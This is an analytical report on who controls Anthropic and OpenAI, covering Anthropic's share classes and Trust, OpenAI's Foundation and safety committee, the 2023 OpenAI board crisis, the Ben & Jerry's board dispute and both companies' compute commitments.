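Coxon's worry is about decisions Anthropic has not yet made, so no witness can settle it. The company's charter, the founding document it files with the state, at least shows who would have the power to make them. A board of directors can hire and dismiss the chief executive and order a release or a delay. An assessor reading a charter should ask who elects the directors, who can remove them, who can change those rules, and who can sue if the directors neglect their duty.

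Checking only who elects the directors can be badly misleading, because someone else may be able to change the election rules. Suppose Maria's company, from the earlier example, lets the villages elect three of its five directors, but its charter lets the holders of 60% of the shares rewrite those rules. The villages control the board until a mining firm buys 60% of the shares and abolishes their seats. They could not have learned of this danger by reading only the clause that grants those seats.

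### How Delaware enforces the duty to the public

OpenAI's company and Anthropic are both Delaware PBCs, so courts judge how their directors balance profit against the public benefit by the lenient standard described earlier. Under the statute, owning shares also doesn't by itself give a director a conflict of interest in balancing these aims. A charter can shield directors from paying damages, and by default that shield applies even if they balance the interests badly. A shareholder who wins a lawsuit is therefore more likely to get a court order requiring or forbidding some action than to get money.

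Only shareholders with a minimum stake can bring such a case, though they can pool their shares to reach it. In a private PBC they need 2% of the shares, while in a listed one they can qualify with $2 million worth instead. At the $852 billion valuation mentioned at the Musk trial, 2% of OpenAI would be worth about $17 billion. *Anthropic goes public* (Vonk, 2026) gives an offer price of $83 a share, at which $2 million buys about 24,100 Anthropic shares. Anthropic's listing therefore allowed many more investors to sue.

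Most of those investors bought shares to make money, and may be as likely to complain that the directors did too much for the public as too little. The lenient standard protects a careful board against both complaints.

Delaware PBCs must also report to their shareholders at least every two years. The report must describe the company's public-benefit goals, the standards the board uses to measure progress, the facts about that progress, and the board's assessment of it. The board chooses the standards, and unless the charter requires more, the company need not publish the report or have it audited. Experts told Ortutay that Anthropic has wide leeway to decide how to measure whether it benefits society.

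Many benefit corporations have failed to meet even stricter reporting requirements. In 2015 the law professor J. Haskell Murray looked for the reports that most other states require these companies to publish, and found that fewer than one in ten in his sample had complied. Listed companies may be more likely to report because they have more lawyers and more readers, and Veeva, for example, does publish a report. But when a company reports against its own standards, the report has the same weakness as the goals Etsy set for itself after giving up its B Lab certification.

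### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic divides money and votes among five classes of shares. The founders had no extra voting power until the listing, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. The structure below took effect when the share sale closed. Anthropic (2026) announced the closing on 20 November.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Claim on profits |
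|---|---|---|---|
| T (one share) | The Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote, which elects the other three directors | No |
| A | Public investors, founders and others | The remaining 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires one | Yes |
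| E | Employees other than the founders | A few specified matters | No |

Selling more shares to the public doesn't reduce the founders' 50.1% of the vote. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares. Together those shares are worth roughly 9% of the company at the $1.5 trillion valuation, yet the founders can outvote everyone else.

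A majority of the seven founders, not Dario Amodei alone, decides how to vote the founders' share, and founders can lose their place in the group by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or giving the others cause to remove them, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026). They would have to sell nearly all their shares to lose their place that way, since Lichtenberg reports that a founder could give away 98% and still have a say. If the founders can't reach a majority, their 50.1% is split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

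Outside investors lost their only seat on the board when Anthropic went public. Under the charter in force in early October, ordinary shareholders elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, and investors with preferred shares elected Yasmin Razavi, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. The general vote, which the founders control, now fills all three seats.

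The Trust has had the right to elect the other four directors, a majority of the board, since February 2026. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), which draws on the final prospectus, reports that one of those four seats needs an additional approval. Who gives that approval matters because, if the founders can withhold it, the Trust can fill only three seats without their agreement, the same number as the founders can fill without the Trust's.

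The trustees choose their own successors by majority vote and serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit. They must notify the board's nominating and governance committee before appointing anyone. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Nasdaq normally expects independent directors to handle nominations, but the Trust's power over the board exempts Anthropic, which has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee. Advance notice gives a founder a chance to object to a trustee before the appointment, but not a veto.

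*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They influence the company mainly by choosing directors and giving advice. They must also approve some of Anthropic's risk reports, but that power is less secure than a right in the charter because it comes from the RSP, which the company has rewritten several times.

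The founders' share can also provide the simple majority needed to give up PBC status, without any public investor's vote. The board would have to propose the change first, so if the charter adds no other requirement, the four directors elected by the Trust are the main obstacle.

### Who can overrule or dissolve the Trust

The rule has changed since 2023, and accounts that leave out the date can seem to contradict each other.

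When Anthropic announced the Trust in 2023, it said that large enough supermajorities of its shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent, but it did not say how large. A sceptical researcher later got the charter from the state of Delaware. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* reports that the thresholds ran as high as 85% of shareholders and 75% of the board. At the highest threshold, anyone with more than 15% of the shareholder votes could have blocked a change.

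By early October 2026, Anthropic's charter no longer let shareholders override the Trust, according to a post by loops. Anthropic could turn the Trust's special share into an ordinary one only with the consent of the Trust and a supermajority of several classes of shareholders. But loops presumed that the trust agreement, which was not public, still let a large majority of shareholders dissolve the Trust.

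The listing gave the founders a role. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the October filing, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Other accounts published after the filing describe a stricter rule that requires all seven founders to agree and shareholders to approve. The two descriptions could refer to the same rule if these shareholders are the employees, whose Class E shares exist to vote on a few protections of this kind. They conflict if public investors also have a vote, or if a simple majority of the founders is enough.

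These summaries don't establish the exact threshold, but according to all of them, the founders can't remove the Trust's power by themselves, and outside investors can't remove it without the founders. An assessor should get the current charter from Delaware and copy the clause word for word, with its date.

Whatever the exact number, the power to override the trustees has shifted. The early rule required near-agreement among the company's owners, including outsiders. On Mowshowitz's reading, everyone who can now override the trustees works at the company the Trust is supposed to oversee. That protects the Trust well against a hostile investor, but less well against Anthropic's leaders if their staff support them.

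If the Trust's share passed to someone not committed to the mission, the directors would still have to follow the charter's public-benefit provisions. KSL reports that Anthropic wanted to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change".

### What sceptics asked about the Trust

In 2024 AI Lab Watch said the Trust might be powerless, since outsiders did not know how easily shareholders could overrule it. The charter, once obtained, answered part of that question, but the researcher wrote that all his concerns still stood in some form and called the absence of anything bad "a small positive update".

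The complaints were much the same two years later. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, described the Trust as opaque and said its rules were still undisclosed. It appeared on 22 October 2026, four days before Anthropic filed publicly for its listing. The LessWrong post asked Anthropic to publish the trust agreement and a separate voting agreement, because the voting agreement might require the Trust to elect particular people.

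Anthropic answered several of the practical questions in its prospectus: how trustees are chosen, how long they serve, which directors they elect and what they have no authority over. It also disclosed that one of the five trustee positions was vacant.

It is less clear who decides whether to release a dangerous model. In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, said he had seen no explicit rule that such decisions go to the board. He called the reliance on five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" and noted that the founders helped choose the first ones.

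Another doubt is whether the trustees know enough about AI safety. Anthropic says in its filing that it wants them to have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. In October the four were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. None of them is known mainly for work on AI safety. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a body for good governance and not for AI safety. Trustees can hire advisers, and experience of running institutions may help them stand up to a chief executive. But they would probably have to rely on others to judge whether a model was dangerous.

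### OpenAI's Foundation and its safety committee

OpenAI's structure is simpler. The OpenAI Foundation can appoint and remove the company's directors, although it owns only a minority of the shares. The Foundation has no shareholders or members, so its directors choose their own successors, much as Anthropic's trustees do.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California wrote conditions into OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring before they agreed not to oppose it. On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This duty is stronger than the balancing PBC law requires of Anthropic's directors. The Foundation must also tell the attorneys general in advance about significant changes to OpenAI's governance.

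The conditions also protect the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. Stokel-Walker reports that, under the memorandum with California, the committee can require changes to safety procedures and halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds. Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee, which consisted of two outside directors in October 2026, but Frazier's remark suggests that its power over a release is less explicit.

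The main weakness at OpenAI is that many people sit on both the nonprofit's board and the company's board. This makes it hard for them to appoint and supervise the company's board independently. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, thinks the settlement is stronger than earlier proposals, but told Stokel-Walker that for people in this position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

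The attorneys general addressed part of this problem by requiring at least two of the Foundation's directors, including the safety committee's chair, to have no seat on the company's board by late October 2026. The chair, Zico Kolter, already met this condition. In September 2026 the Foundation added Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had been one of Anthropic's first trustees. He attends the company's board meetings but can't vote there. The two separate directors can object to a Foundation decision, but the larger group that sits on both boards can outvote them.

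OpenAI also has an outside enforcer that Anthropic lacks. Attorneys general supervise charities and can take the Foundation to court if it neglects its purpose. Anthropic was never a charity, so no attorney general had reason to set terms like these. In 2023, lawyers involved in the Trust's design wrote that the company, or shareholders with a large stake held for long enough, could enforce the trust agreement, but they described no such right for the public the Trust is meant to benefit.

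### A safety delay that the founders oppose

Suppose a new model is ready for release. Some directors think the tests were rushed and want to wait three months, while the founders want to release it now.

At Anthropic, management would normally go ahead with a release unless the board stopped it. The trustees can't order a delay themselves, so the outcome depends on how the directors vote. The table assumes that the three directors elected through the founders' share all vote for release.

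| Directors elected by the Trust | Vote for delay | Vote for release | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four want a delay | 4 | 3 | Delay |
| Three want a delay, one wants release | 3 | 4 | Release |
| Three want a delay, the fourth seat is empty | 3 | 3 | Depends on the rule for ties |

The last row is realistic because one of the Trust's directors resigned in May 2026 and the Trust had not replaced him by early October. Under the charter at the time, the chief executive broke ties if he was a director and had no conflict of interest. Dario Amodei would therefore have broken the tie, and the model would have been released. An assessor should check whether the new charter keeps this rule and whether the seat is filled before relying on the Trust's majority.

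If all four Trust directors vote for the delay, the founders can't remove them, because their 50.1% has no effect on those seats. The founders can try to persuade the trustees to replace a director, or ask the employees to help them overrule the Trust. The board could dismiss Amodei as chief executive. On paper, the delay holds as long as the Trust's directors stay united and the employees don't side with the founders.

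At OpenAI, an internal group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, then Sam Altman, or someone he designates, decides whether to release it. If he approves the release but the safety committee orders a halt, the company has to comply. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman have no special class of shares that would let them reverse the order.

Their best option would be to persuade the Foundation's board, which could press the committee to relent or change the committee's members. If the board backs its committee, the delay holds. Many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board with Altman. The attorneys general might object if they saw a sudden change of committee members as an attempt to evade the agreement.

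OpenAI's committee has more direct power because it can stop a release without winning a board vote. Anthropic's Trust is more separate from the company because its trustees do not sit on the board they elect. The charters don't show whether either body would keep its power after using it.

### A safety delay that outside shareholders oppose

Now suppose the founders and directors agree on the delay, the share price falls by a third, and every outside investor wants the model released.

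At Anthropic, the investors could nominate rival candidates for the three board seats filled by the general vote, but even with every Class A vote, those candidates would lose by 50.1% to 49.9%. Amazon and Google held 14.6% and 13.4% of the stock after the sale, according to Zinner, but their Class N shares carry no vote for these seats.

The investors' chances improve only if the founders disagree. Suppose one founder has left and the other six are split three against three. If 80% of the Class A votes then go to the rival candidates, 80% of the founders' votes also go to them, and the investors win all three seats. The four directors elected by the Trust could still keep the delay in place by four votes to three.

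Investors would gain more lasting influence once the founders' share disappeared, because Class A holders would then control the general vote. But the board would divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, so investors could not replace all the directors they elect at a single meeting, and the Trust would still choose most of the board's members.

The OpenAI Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, so Microsoft, the employees and the other investors could not vote them out even if they all agreed. These investors together held 74% of the shares after the restructuring.

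Investors in either company could sue, but at Anthropic they would probably lose if the directors had decided carefully, because the legal standard is lenient. A case against OpenAI's directors would be even harder to win, because OpenAI's agreement with the attorneys general forbids the directors to consider investors' losses when deciding safety questions.

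## Whether independent overseers can use their powers

A charter can give directors the right to dismiss a chief executive or stop a release, but it can't make researchers stay or a cloud company keep supplying computing power. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board had full legal control of the company, yet it had to reinstate its chief executive within five days of dismissing him. An assessor should therefore ask not only who holds the votes but also who could leave, how quickly, and whether they have somewhere to go.

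Only two boards of this kind have broken down in public, OpenAI's and that of the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. Legal scholars have drawn nearly opposite lessons from them.

### Five days at OpenAI

Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, reconstruct the crisis mainly from press reports. OpenAI's board then had three members who worked at the company (Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever) and three outsiders (Helen Toner, Adam D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley). At noon on Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders told Altman on a video call that they were dismissing him as chief executive and director. Brockman, who chaired the board but was not on the call, resigned that day. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Microsoft, which held 49% of the for-profit company, had only a few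 minutes' warning.

The board said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it, but gave no examples. Microsoft and other investors pressed for his return. When OpenAI's strategy chief told the directors that they could not have a duty to let the company collapse, one of them answered that its destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission". The charter put the mission ahead of investors, so this reading was defensible, but it was unlikely to persuade the managers whose help the board needed.

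On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch. In response, Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new research team, and it assured OpenAI's other employees of jobs too. On Monday about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Murati signed it, as did Sutskever, who had helped dismiss Altman three days earlier.

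The board gave in on Wednesday. Altman returned as chief executive, and only D'Angelo remained of the directors who had dismissed him. Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings but gave up that right in 2024 under pressure from competition regulators.

The directors explained themselves only later. In December 2023 Toner said they had wanted to make OpenAI "more able to achieve its mission". It emerged that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release only afterwards. Altman had also reportedly clashed with Toner over her brief on costly signals (described earlier), which praised Anthropic's caution. At the Musk trial in 2026, Toner and Sutskever both testified about Altman's honesty.

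Accounts differ on how much safety had to do with the board's decision. Shear said within days that the board had not acted over any specific disagreement about safety. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which attributed the decision to a loss of trust rather than concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The distinction may matter less than it seems, because directors who rely on a chief executive to tell them about risks can't oversee safety if they don't believe him.

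### Ben & Jerry's from 2000 to 2026

When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to a board on which nine of the eleven directors were independent and chose their own successors. The board had primary responsibility for the company's social mission and for protecting its brand. Unilever controlled finance and operations and appointed the chief executive. Employees answered to the chief executive, so the independent directors had no staff of their own.

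The arrangement held for two decades without an open conflict. By the board's own account, it objected in 2008 to a plan to close a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, and Unilever kept the factory open, but few people heard about the objection.

In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank and let its Israeli licensee's contract expire at the end of 2022. The chief executive had added a sentence, against the board's wishes, saying that the brand would stay in Israel under a different arrangement, and the board publicly disowned it. According to Fried and Reiter, Israeli law forbids a company from refusing customers because of their location, so ending sales in the settlements probably meant ending them throughout Israel.

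At least six American states told their pension funds to sell Unilever's securities, and the licensee, Avi Zinger, sued. In June 2022 Unilever settled with him by permanently transferring to him the right to sell the ice cream in Israel and the West Bank under Hebrew and Arabic names. The board sued Unilever in July and settled in December, winning $5 million for human rights groups and a promise to buy from Palestinian almond growers. The board sued again in November 2024, accusing Unilever of blocking the donations and censoring its statements on Gaza. Unilever denied both accusations. An arbitrator had already found that Unilever's objection to the first choice of charities was reasonable.

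Unilever spun off its ice cream brands in December 2025 as the Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum limited directors on Ben & Jerry's independent board to nine years and counted years already served, which removed the chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. By late January 2026, only the two company appointees were left.

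The independent directors sued, with little success so far. In August, a federal judge dismissed seven of their ten claims and part of an eighth, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026). He held that the merger agreement gave them no right to sue on the company's behalf, even over the appointment and removal of directors. They can still sue over the new eligibility rules and missed payments.

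Days later Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors with experience in civil rights, free speech and environmental justice (Mirza, 2026, *Ben & Jerry’s adds three board members to boost social mission*). Co-founder Ben Cohen objected that the company had added them improperly, and a spokesperson replied that the appointments followed the merger agreement (Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*).

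In September, Magnum accused Mittal of abusive and discriminatory conduct, according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026). She is suing Magnum and Unilever for defamation and says they set out to discredit her for supporting Palestinian rights. Neerman (2026) reports in *Long summer boosts sales at Magnum* that by late October the founders were trying to separate Ben & Jerry's from Magnum.

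### The theory that overseers will do too little

In the original version described earlier, amoral drift happens because small shareholders sell to a bidder who will drop a company's ethical commitments. The law professor Roberto Tallarita applied the idea to AI companies two weeks after the OpenAI crisis. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* later argued that OpenAI and Anthropic had built defences against shareholders when the greater danger came from their own staff and suppliers.

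The argument starts with how young AI companies pay for scarce researchers and enormous computing power. They can't afford to pay entirely in cash, so they also offer shares, which changes what the researchers and suppliers want. Ordinary employees have reasons to resist a single-minded pursuit of profit because it can lead to lower wages or lost jobs, and ordinary suppliers mainly want a customer that stays solvent. A sought-after AI researcher with shares has less to fear from a risky strategy and a great deal to gain if it works.

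An investor who dislikes a decision can complain or sell, but researchers or the company's computer supplier can stop it from functioning by leaving. The chapter uses the term "superstakeholders" for those with both a large stake in profits and this kind of leverage. A charter's voting rules don't restrain them. Overseers who see little of the daily work may not notice how far these groups have moved from the mission until they try to enforce it. The overseers then have to retreat or risk destroying the company, and directors with more commercial priorities replace them.

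The chapter suggests tying employees' shares to safety results, with an outside body such as Anthropic's Trust judging those results. It acknowledges that safety is hard to measure and that shares typically pay out after about three years, while some harms may take decades to appear. It also considers bonds that a company need not repay if it meets its social goals, and cheap loans that turn into shares if the founders abandon the mission. Either would raise cash to pay staff and suppliers, but few investors would buy them. The chapter concludes that the public shouldn't rely on companies' private arrangements for protection against serious dangers.

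### The theory that overseers will do too much

Fried and Reiter accept that overseers may give way to commercial pressure, but they think scholars have neglected the opposite danger, that overseers may impose large losses on investors and damage the mission as well. They call this combination "Ben & Jerry's risk". It arises because overseers choose their own successors, other people bear the consequences of their mistakes, and benefiting humanity is too open-ended a goal for anyone to write a contract that rewards overseers for achieving it.

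By one count, only three companies have combined profit-seeking investors with overseers who can override them for a purpose sharply at odds with profit: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. The count leaves out Patagonia because it has no profit-seeking investors. It also leaves out Novo Nordisk because the Novo Nordisk Foundation pays for its grants out of the company's profits, so its interests are mostly the same as other shareholders'.

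Their preferred safeguard is a "kill switch", a rule that lets a large majority of investors remove the overseers. When they published the paper in May 2026, they believed that Anthropic had one and that OpenAI and Ben & Jerry's did not. They expect the switch to work mainly as a deterrent, because overseers who could lose their posts will avoid extreme decisions. They also argue that investors would be unlikely to use it against overseers responding to a real threat to humanity, partly for fear of public anger or government intervention. Fried told Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, that overseers could "push things in a certain direction, but they can't go too far".

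The drawback, which the paper acknowledges, is that overseers may become too timid. A kill switch is most dangerous when the evidence is ambiguous, as it was in Anthropic's own tests for biological weapons. Investors who stood to lose billions from a delay could sincerely conclude that the overseers were exaggerating the risk.

### How the theories fare against the two cases

Amoral drift explains the outcome at OpenAI well, though the chapter presents its account of the crisis as speculation. Microsoft was an investor and supplied the computing power, and Altman had once said that losing its servers would effectively paralyse the company's work. Many employees held valuable shares, and investors were talking of marking them down to zero. But the 700 people who signed were not necessarily all defending their money. Suppose 250 employees wanted Altman back no matter what, and most of the others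 wanted to work wherever their colleagues did. Once the first group had signed, the others would have had good reason to follow. Some employees may also have believed in Altman, or resented a dismissal that nobody would explain.

The theory explains much less about Ben & Jerry's, where employees and suppliers with shares played no visible part. The pressure came from politicians, state pension funds, a licensee, and an owner worried about its own shareholders. This pattern is closer to the older account of how companies drift.

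Fried and Reiter's theory fits Ben & Jerry's better, but they probably overstate the damage. They report that Unilever lost almost $10 billion of market value in a short period around the announcement, and Gioino puts the fall at $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months. But Unilever had published disappointing results in the same week, and its chief executive's departure also followed a failed attempt to buy a large consumer health business. Fried discloses that he served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.

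It is also debatable how much these disputes harmed the mission. Zinger's licence was about to expire and he now has permanent rights, so the directors got the opposite of what they wanted on sales. However, he can't use the English trademarks, and the directors won money for causes they supported. At OpenAI, Altman stayed, and Sutskever and other safety researchers later left. Some of them might have left even if the board had done nothing, because they disagreed with the company's direction.

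A kill switch would probably have let Unilever remove the Ben & Jerry's directors in 2021. At OpenAI it would have added little, because the staff's threat to quit forced out most of the directors faster than investors could have organised a vote, though it might have discouraged the directors from dismissing Altman in the first place. That would have been good only if they were wrong about him, and the theory gives no way to tell whether they were.

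Anthropic's listing has since changed who holds its switch. If Mowshowitz reads the new rules correctly, the switch has passed from the investors Fried and Reiter wanted to protect to the founders and employees. The superstakeholders the Harvard chapter warns about would then be among those who hold it.

### Too much power, poor execution or too few allies

OpenAI's board had ample legal power but used it badly. It surprised OpenAI's largest investor, gave employees no evidence to weigh against their loyalty to Altman, and chose an interim chief executive who soon sided with him. The only board member with a following among the researchers changed his mind within three days. The board might have survived if it had first documented its case, secured a successor and spoken to senior staff. But those preparations would have risked a leak, and employees would still have had Microsoft's job offer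 to fall back on.

The Ben & Jerry's directors had less power than their announcement implied. They could declare that sales would end, but Unilever controlled the contracts, the money and the employees who ran the website. The founders publicly supported the decision but no longer had votes. The directors seem to have had too much power only in the narrow sense that they could start a dispute they had no means of winning.

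A lack of allies therefore seems the best explanation common to both cases, with poor execution making matters worse at OpenAI. This judgement rests on only two cases, which can support very little. If only 22% of such boards were bound to fail, a random pair would both fail about one time in twenty, so two failures out of two are compatible with a fairly low failure rate. The pair isn't random either, because scholars noticed these boards when they broke down and built their theories to explain the breakdowns. Failure also looks less frequent when measured over time, since the two boards had operated for a combined 26 years or so before their crises, or one breakdown per 13 years of operation.

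Although their conclusions differ, both theories suggest watching for overseers who do too little in the next few years. Fried and Reiter doubt that OpenAI's present overseers will soon repeat anything like the board's 2023 firing of Sam Altman. Rivals have caught up, so holding OpenAI back would achieve less, and if it abandoned a project, its engineers could continue the work elsewhere. A more valuable company also gives the Foundation's directors more to spend on causes they favour.

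### Signs that an overseer is working

Outsiders rarely see overseers make a decision, but they can often see whether the overseers have what they would need to make one.

| Sign | What to ask | What happened in the two cases |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Do they hear from staff and outside testers, or only from management? | OpenAI's directors learned of ChatGPT after its release |
| Staff | Does anyone work for them and not for the chief executive? | Ben & Jerry's chief executive rewrote the board's announcement |
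| Budget | Can the company cut off their money? | Unilever stopped funding the Ben & Jerry's Foundation |
| Expertise | Can they judge a technical claim themselves? | OpenAI's board had AI researchers and still lost |
| Public dissent | Has anyone opposed management openly and kept the post? | Most of OpenAI's dissenting directors lost their seats |
| Vacancies | How long do seats stay empty, and who fills them? | Ben & Jerry's had no independent directors for seven months |

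Funding is one of the easier signs to check. The Ben & Jerry's Foundation, a charity that independent directors helped to run, received about $5 million a year until June 2025, when Unilever ended the payments, saying the trustees had resisted an audit. *Ben & Jerry's Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored* (Harvey, 2026) reports that a year later the charity said its operations were at risk, while Magnum said it was "firmly committed" to funding it. Anthropic's Trust also depends on the company it oversees. Fried and Reiter understand that Anthropic pays it a modest amount for expenses. The OpenAI Foundation is far richer, but most of its wealth is in shares of the company it may need to restrain.

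The Trust has often been short of members. Two of its five original trustees had left and not been replaced when the Harvard chapter appeared in 2025. It had three trustees in January 2026 and four in October. Vacancies leave fewer people to read risk reports and question directors, though they may only reflect a careful search. Since April, the Trust has been able to request outside reviews of those reports, which has improved its access to information.

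Overseers' expertise counts for less if the company picks them. The new Ben & Jerry's directors have suitable backgrounds for a social mission, but no independent directors were left to choose them.

Neither Anthropic's Trust nor OpenAI's safety committee is known to have publicly blocked a release. That could mean that these bodies are weak, that management anticipates their objections, or that they win arguments in private, as the Ben & Jerry's board says it did over the Waterbury factory. Either body could help outsiders tell which explanation is right by publishing each year how many decisions it had reviewed, delayed or changed, without revealing what they were.

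## Pressure from investors, suppliers and employee shareholders

Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board in November 2023, but it supplied the company with money and servers and offered jobs to its staff, and the board reversed its firing of Sam Altman within five days. Funders rarely act so openly, and most of their influence leaves no public trace, so an assessor has to begin by measuring how much a company depends on them.

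### How a funder can influence a company without a vote

Suppose Maria's testing company spends $1 million a month and has $6 million in the bank. Her investors never mention the villages or ask her for anything. But she will soon need more money from them and knows they like the mining contracts, so she puts off hiring village staff until the new money arrives. We can measure this kind of pressure by how long a company could pay its bills without raising more money.

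Contracts can make the pressure explicit. An investor may agree to pay in instalments, each released only when the company reaches a revenue target. If the company holds back a product for safety reasons and misses the target, it loses the instalment. Listed companies have to publish their most important contracts, though they can black out some terms.

A supplier of computing power can deliver late, raise its prices or give the capacity to a rival. How much this matters depends on how much notice the supplier must give and who else could provide the capacity. SpaceX, which also owns a rival AI developer, disclosed in its prospectus that Anthropic would pay it $1.25 billion a month for computing power until May 2029, and that either company could end the deal with 90 days' notice.

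Employees who own shares gain when the company grows and can leave if it doesn't, which is the danger emphasised in the theory of amoral drift. An assessor can estimate this pressure from the value of employees' shares and how soon they can sell them.

Computing providers plausibly tend to prefer developers that maximise profit. Some policy writers go further and conclude that only such developers can stay at the frontier, because providers will not spend billions on one that might withhold its models for altruistic reasons. This is too strong as a rule. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in February 2026, and nine months later seven chip and cloud companies bought more than $20 billion of its shares.

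### Anthropic's computing bills

Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases totaled about $895.4 billion in early November 2026, nearly all of it for computing, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. The payments are spread over about two decades. They include at least $276 billion that Anthropic owes three cloud companies whether or not it uses the capacity, according to Sean (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. Anthropic owes Google $121.3 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft about $45 billion. It can end those three contracts if the supplier commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it.

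Anthropic has committed to spending billions on compute, but the customers who are supposed to cover these bills can leave at any time, according to the headline of *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026).

When a company's bills are fixed, growth greatly improves its finances and a slowdown badly hurts them. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that computing and infrastructure cost Anthropic about twice its revenue in the first half of 2025 but only 55% of it a year later, because revenue grew faster than the bills. If revenue in the first half of 2026 had been a third lower and the bills the same, the bills would have taken 82% of revenue.

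About $70.7 billion of the commitments fall due in the twelve months after 30 September 2026. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from its November share sales, Zinner reports, so the ratio is

$70.7 billion ÷ $117 billion ≈ 60%.

Anthropic could therefore pay a year of these bills from the sale alone. By Mowshowitz's reading of the October filing, it also had about $131 billion on hand before the sale, and counting that money lowers the ratio to about 29%. Anthropic also looks able to afford a safety delay. If holding back a model cost a fifth of one quarter's revenue, at the third-quarter level of $17 billion, the company would lose $3.4 billion, or 3% of the money from the sale. For at least the next year, Anthropic's leaders would have trouble arguing that they had to release a model to pay the bills.

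The ratio leaves out salaries and any capacity Anthropic has yet to order. Computing under short-term contracts cost it $5.0 billion in the third quarter, which was the main reason for an operating loss of $567 million. The ratio also leaves out revenue, which makes the company look more fragile than it is. Most importantly, it covers only one year. The full commitments are nearly eight times what the sale raised. The pressure to grow comes from the later ones, which Anthropic can meet only if revenue keeps growing or investors provide more money.

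In the 2023 version of its RSP, Anthropic promised to "manage our plans and finances to support a pause in model training". Later versions left this out. The company could still afford a short pause, but it has taken on large bills that would continue through a long one.

Mowshowitz also notes that Anthropic's business plan depends on using AI to improve AI, and that the company told investors it would lose to its rivals if it failed at this. Under Anthropic's RSP, AI improving AI beyond a certain speed is a reason for extra precautions. Investors are therefore funding progress towards one of the company's own danger thresholds.

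### Suppliers that are also shareholders and lenders

Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic's stock and Google owns 13.4%, but their shares carry no general vote. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that such shares generally gain voting rights when sold to an unaffiliated buyer. The two companies also sell Claude to their own cloud customers, and PitchBook (2026) describes them as Anthropic's largest revenue counterparties as well as its largest investors. If either withdrew its support, Anthropic would lose income, capital and computing power at the same time.

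Amazon and Anthropic depend on each other. Amazon recorded $16.8 billion of pre-tax gains on its Anthropic stake in the first quarter of 2026, according to Fortune (2026), so a threat that damaged Anthropic would also damage Amazon.

Seven companies bought shares privately alongside the public offering: Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and a subsidiary of the chip manufacturer TSMC. Five of them already sold chips or computing capacity to Anthropic, directly or through partners.

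Suppliers have more leverage through their contracts than through shares. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google could tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Broadcom agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes, a form of debt, instead of cash rent for equipment. The notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during a breach period as defined in the contract, and the interest is added to the debt every quarter. Over three years, $1 billion of rent would become a debt of $1.31 billion at the lower rate or $1.47 billion at the higher one.

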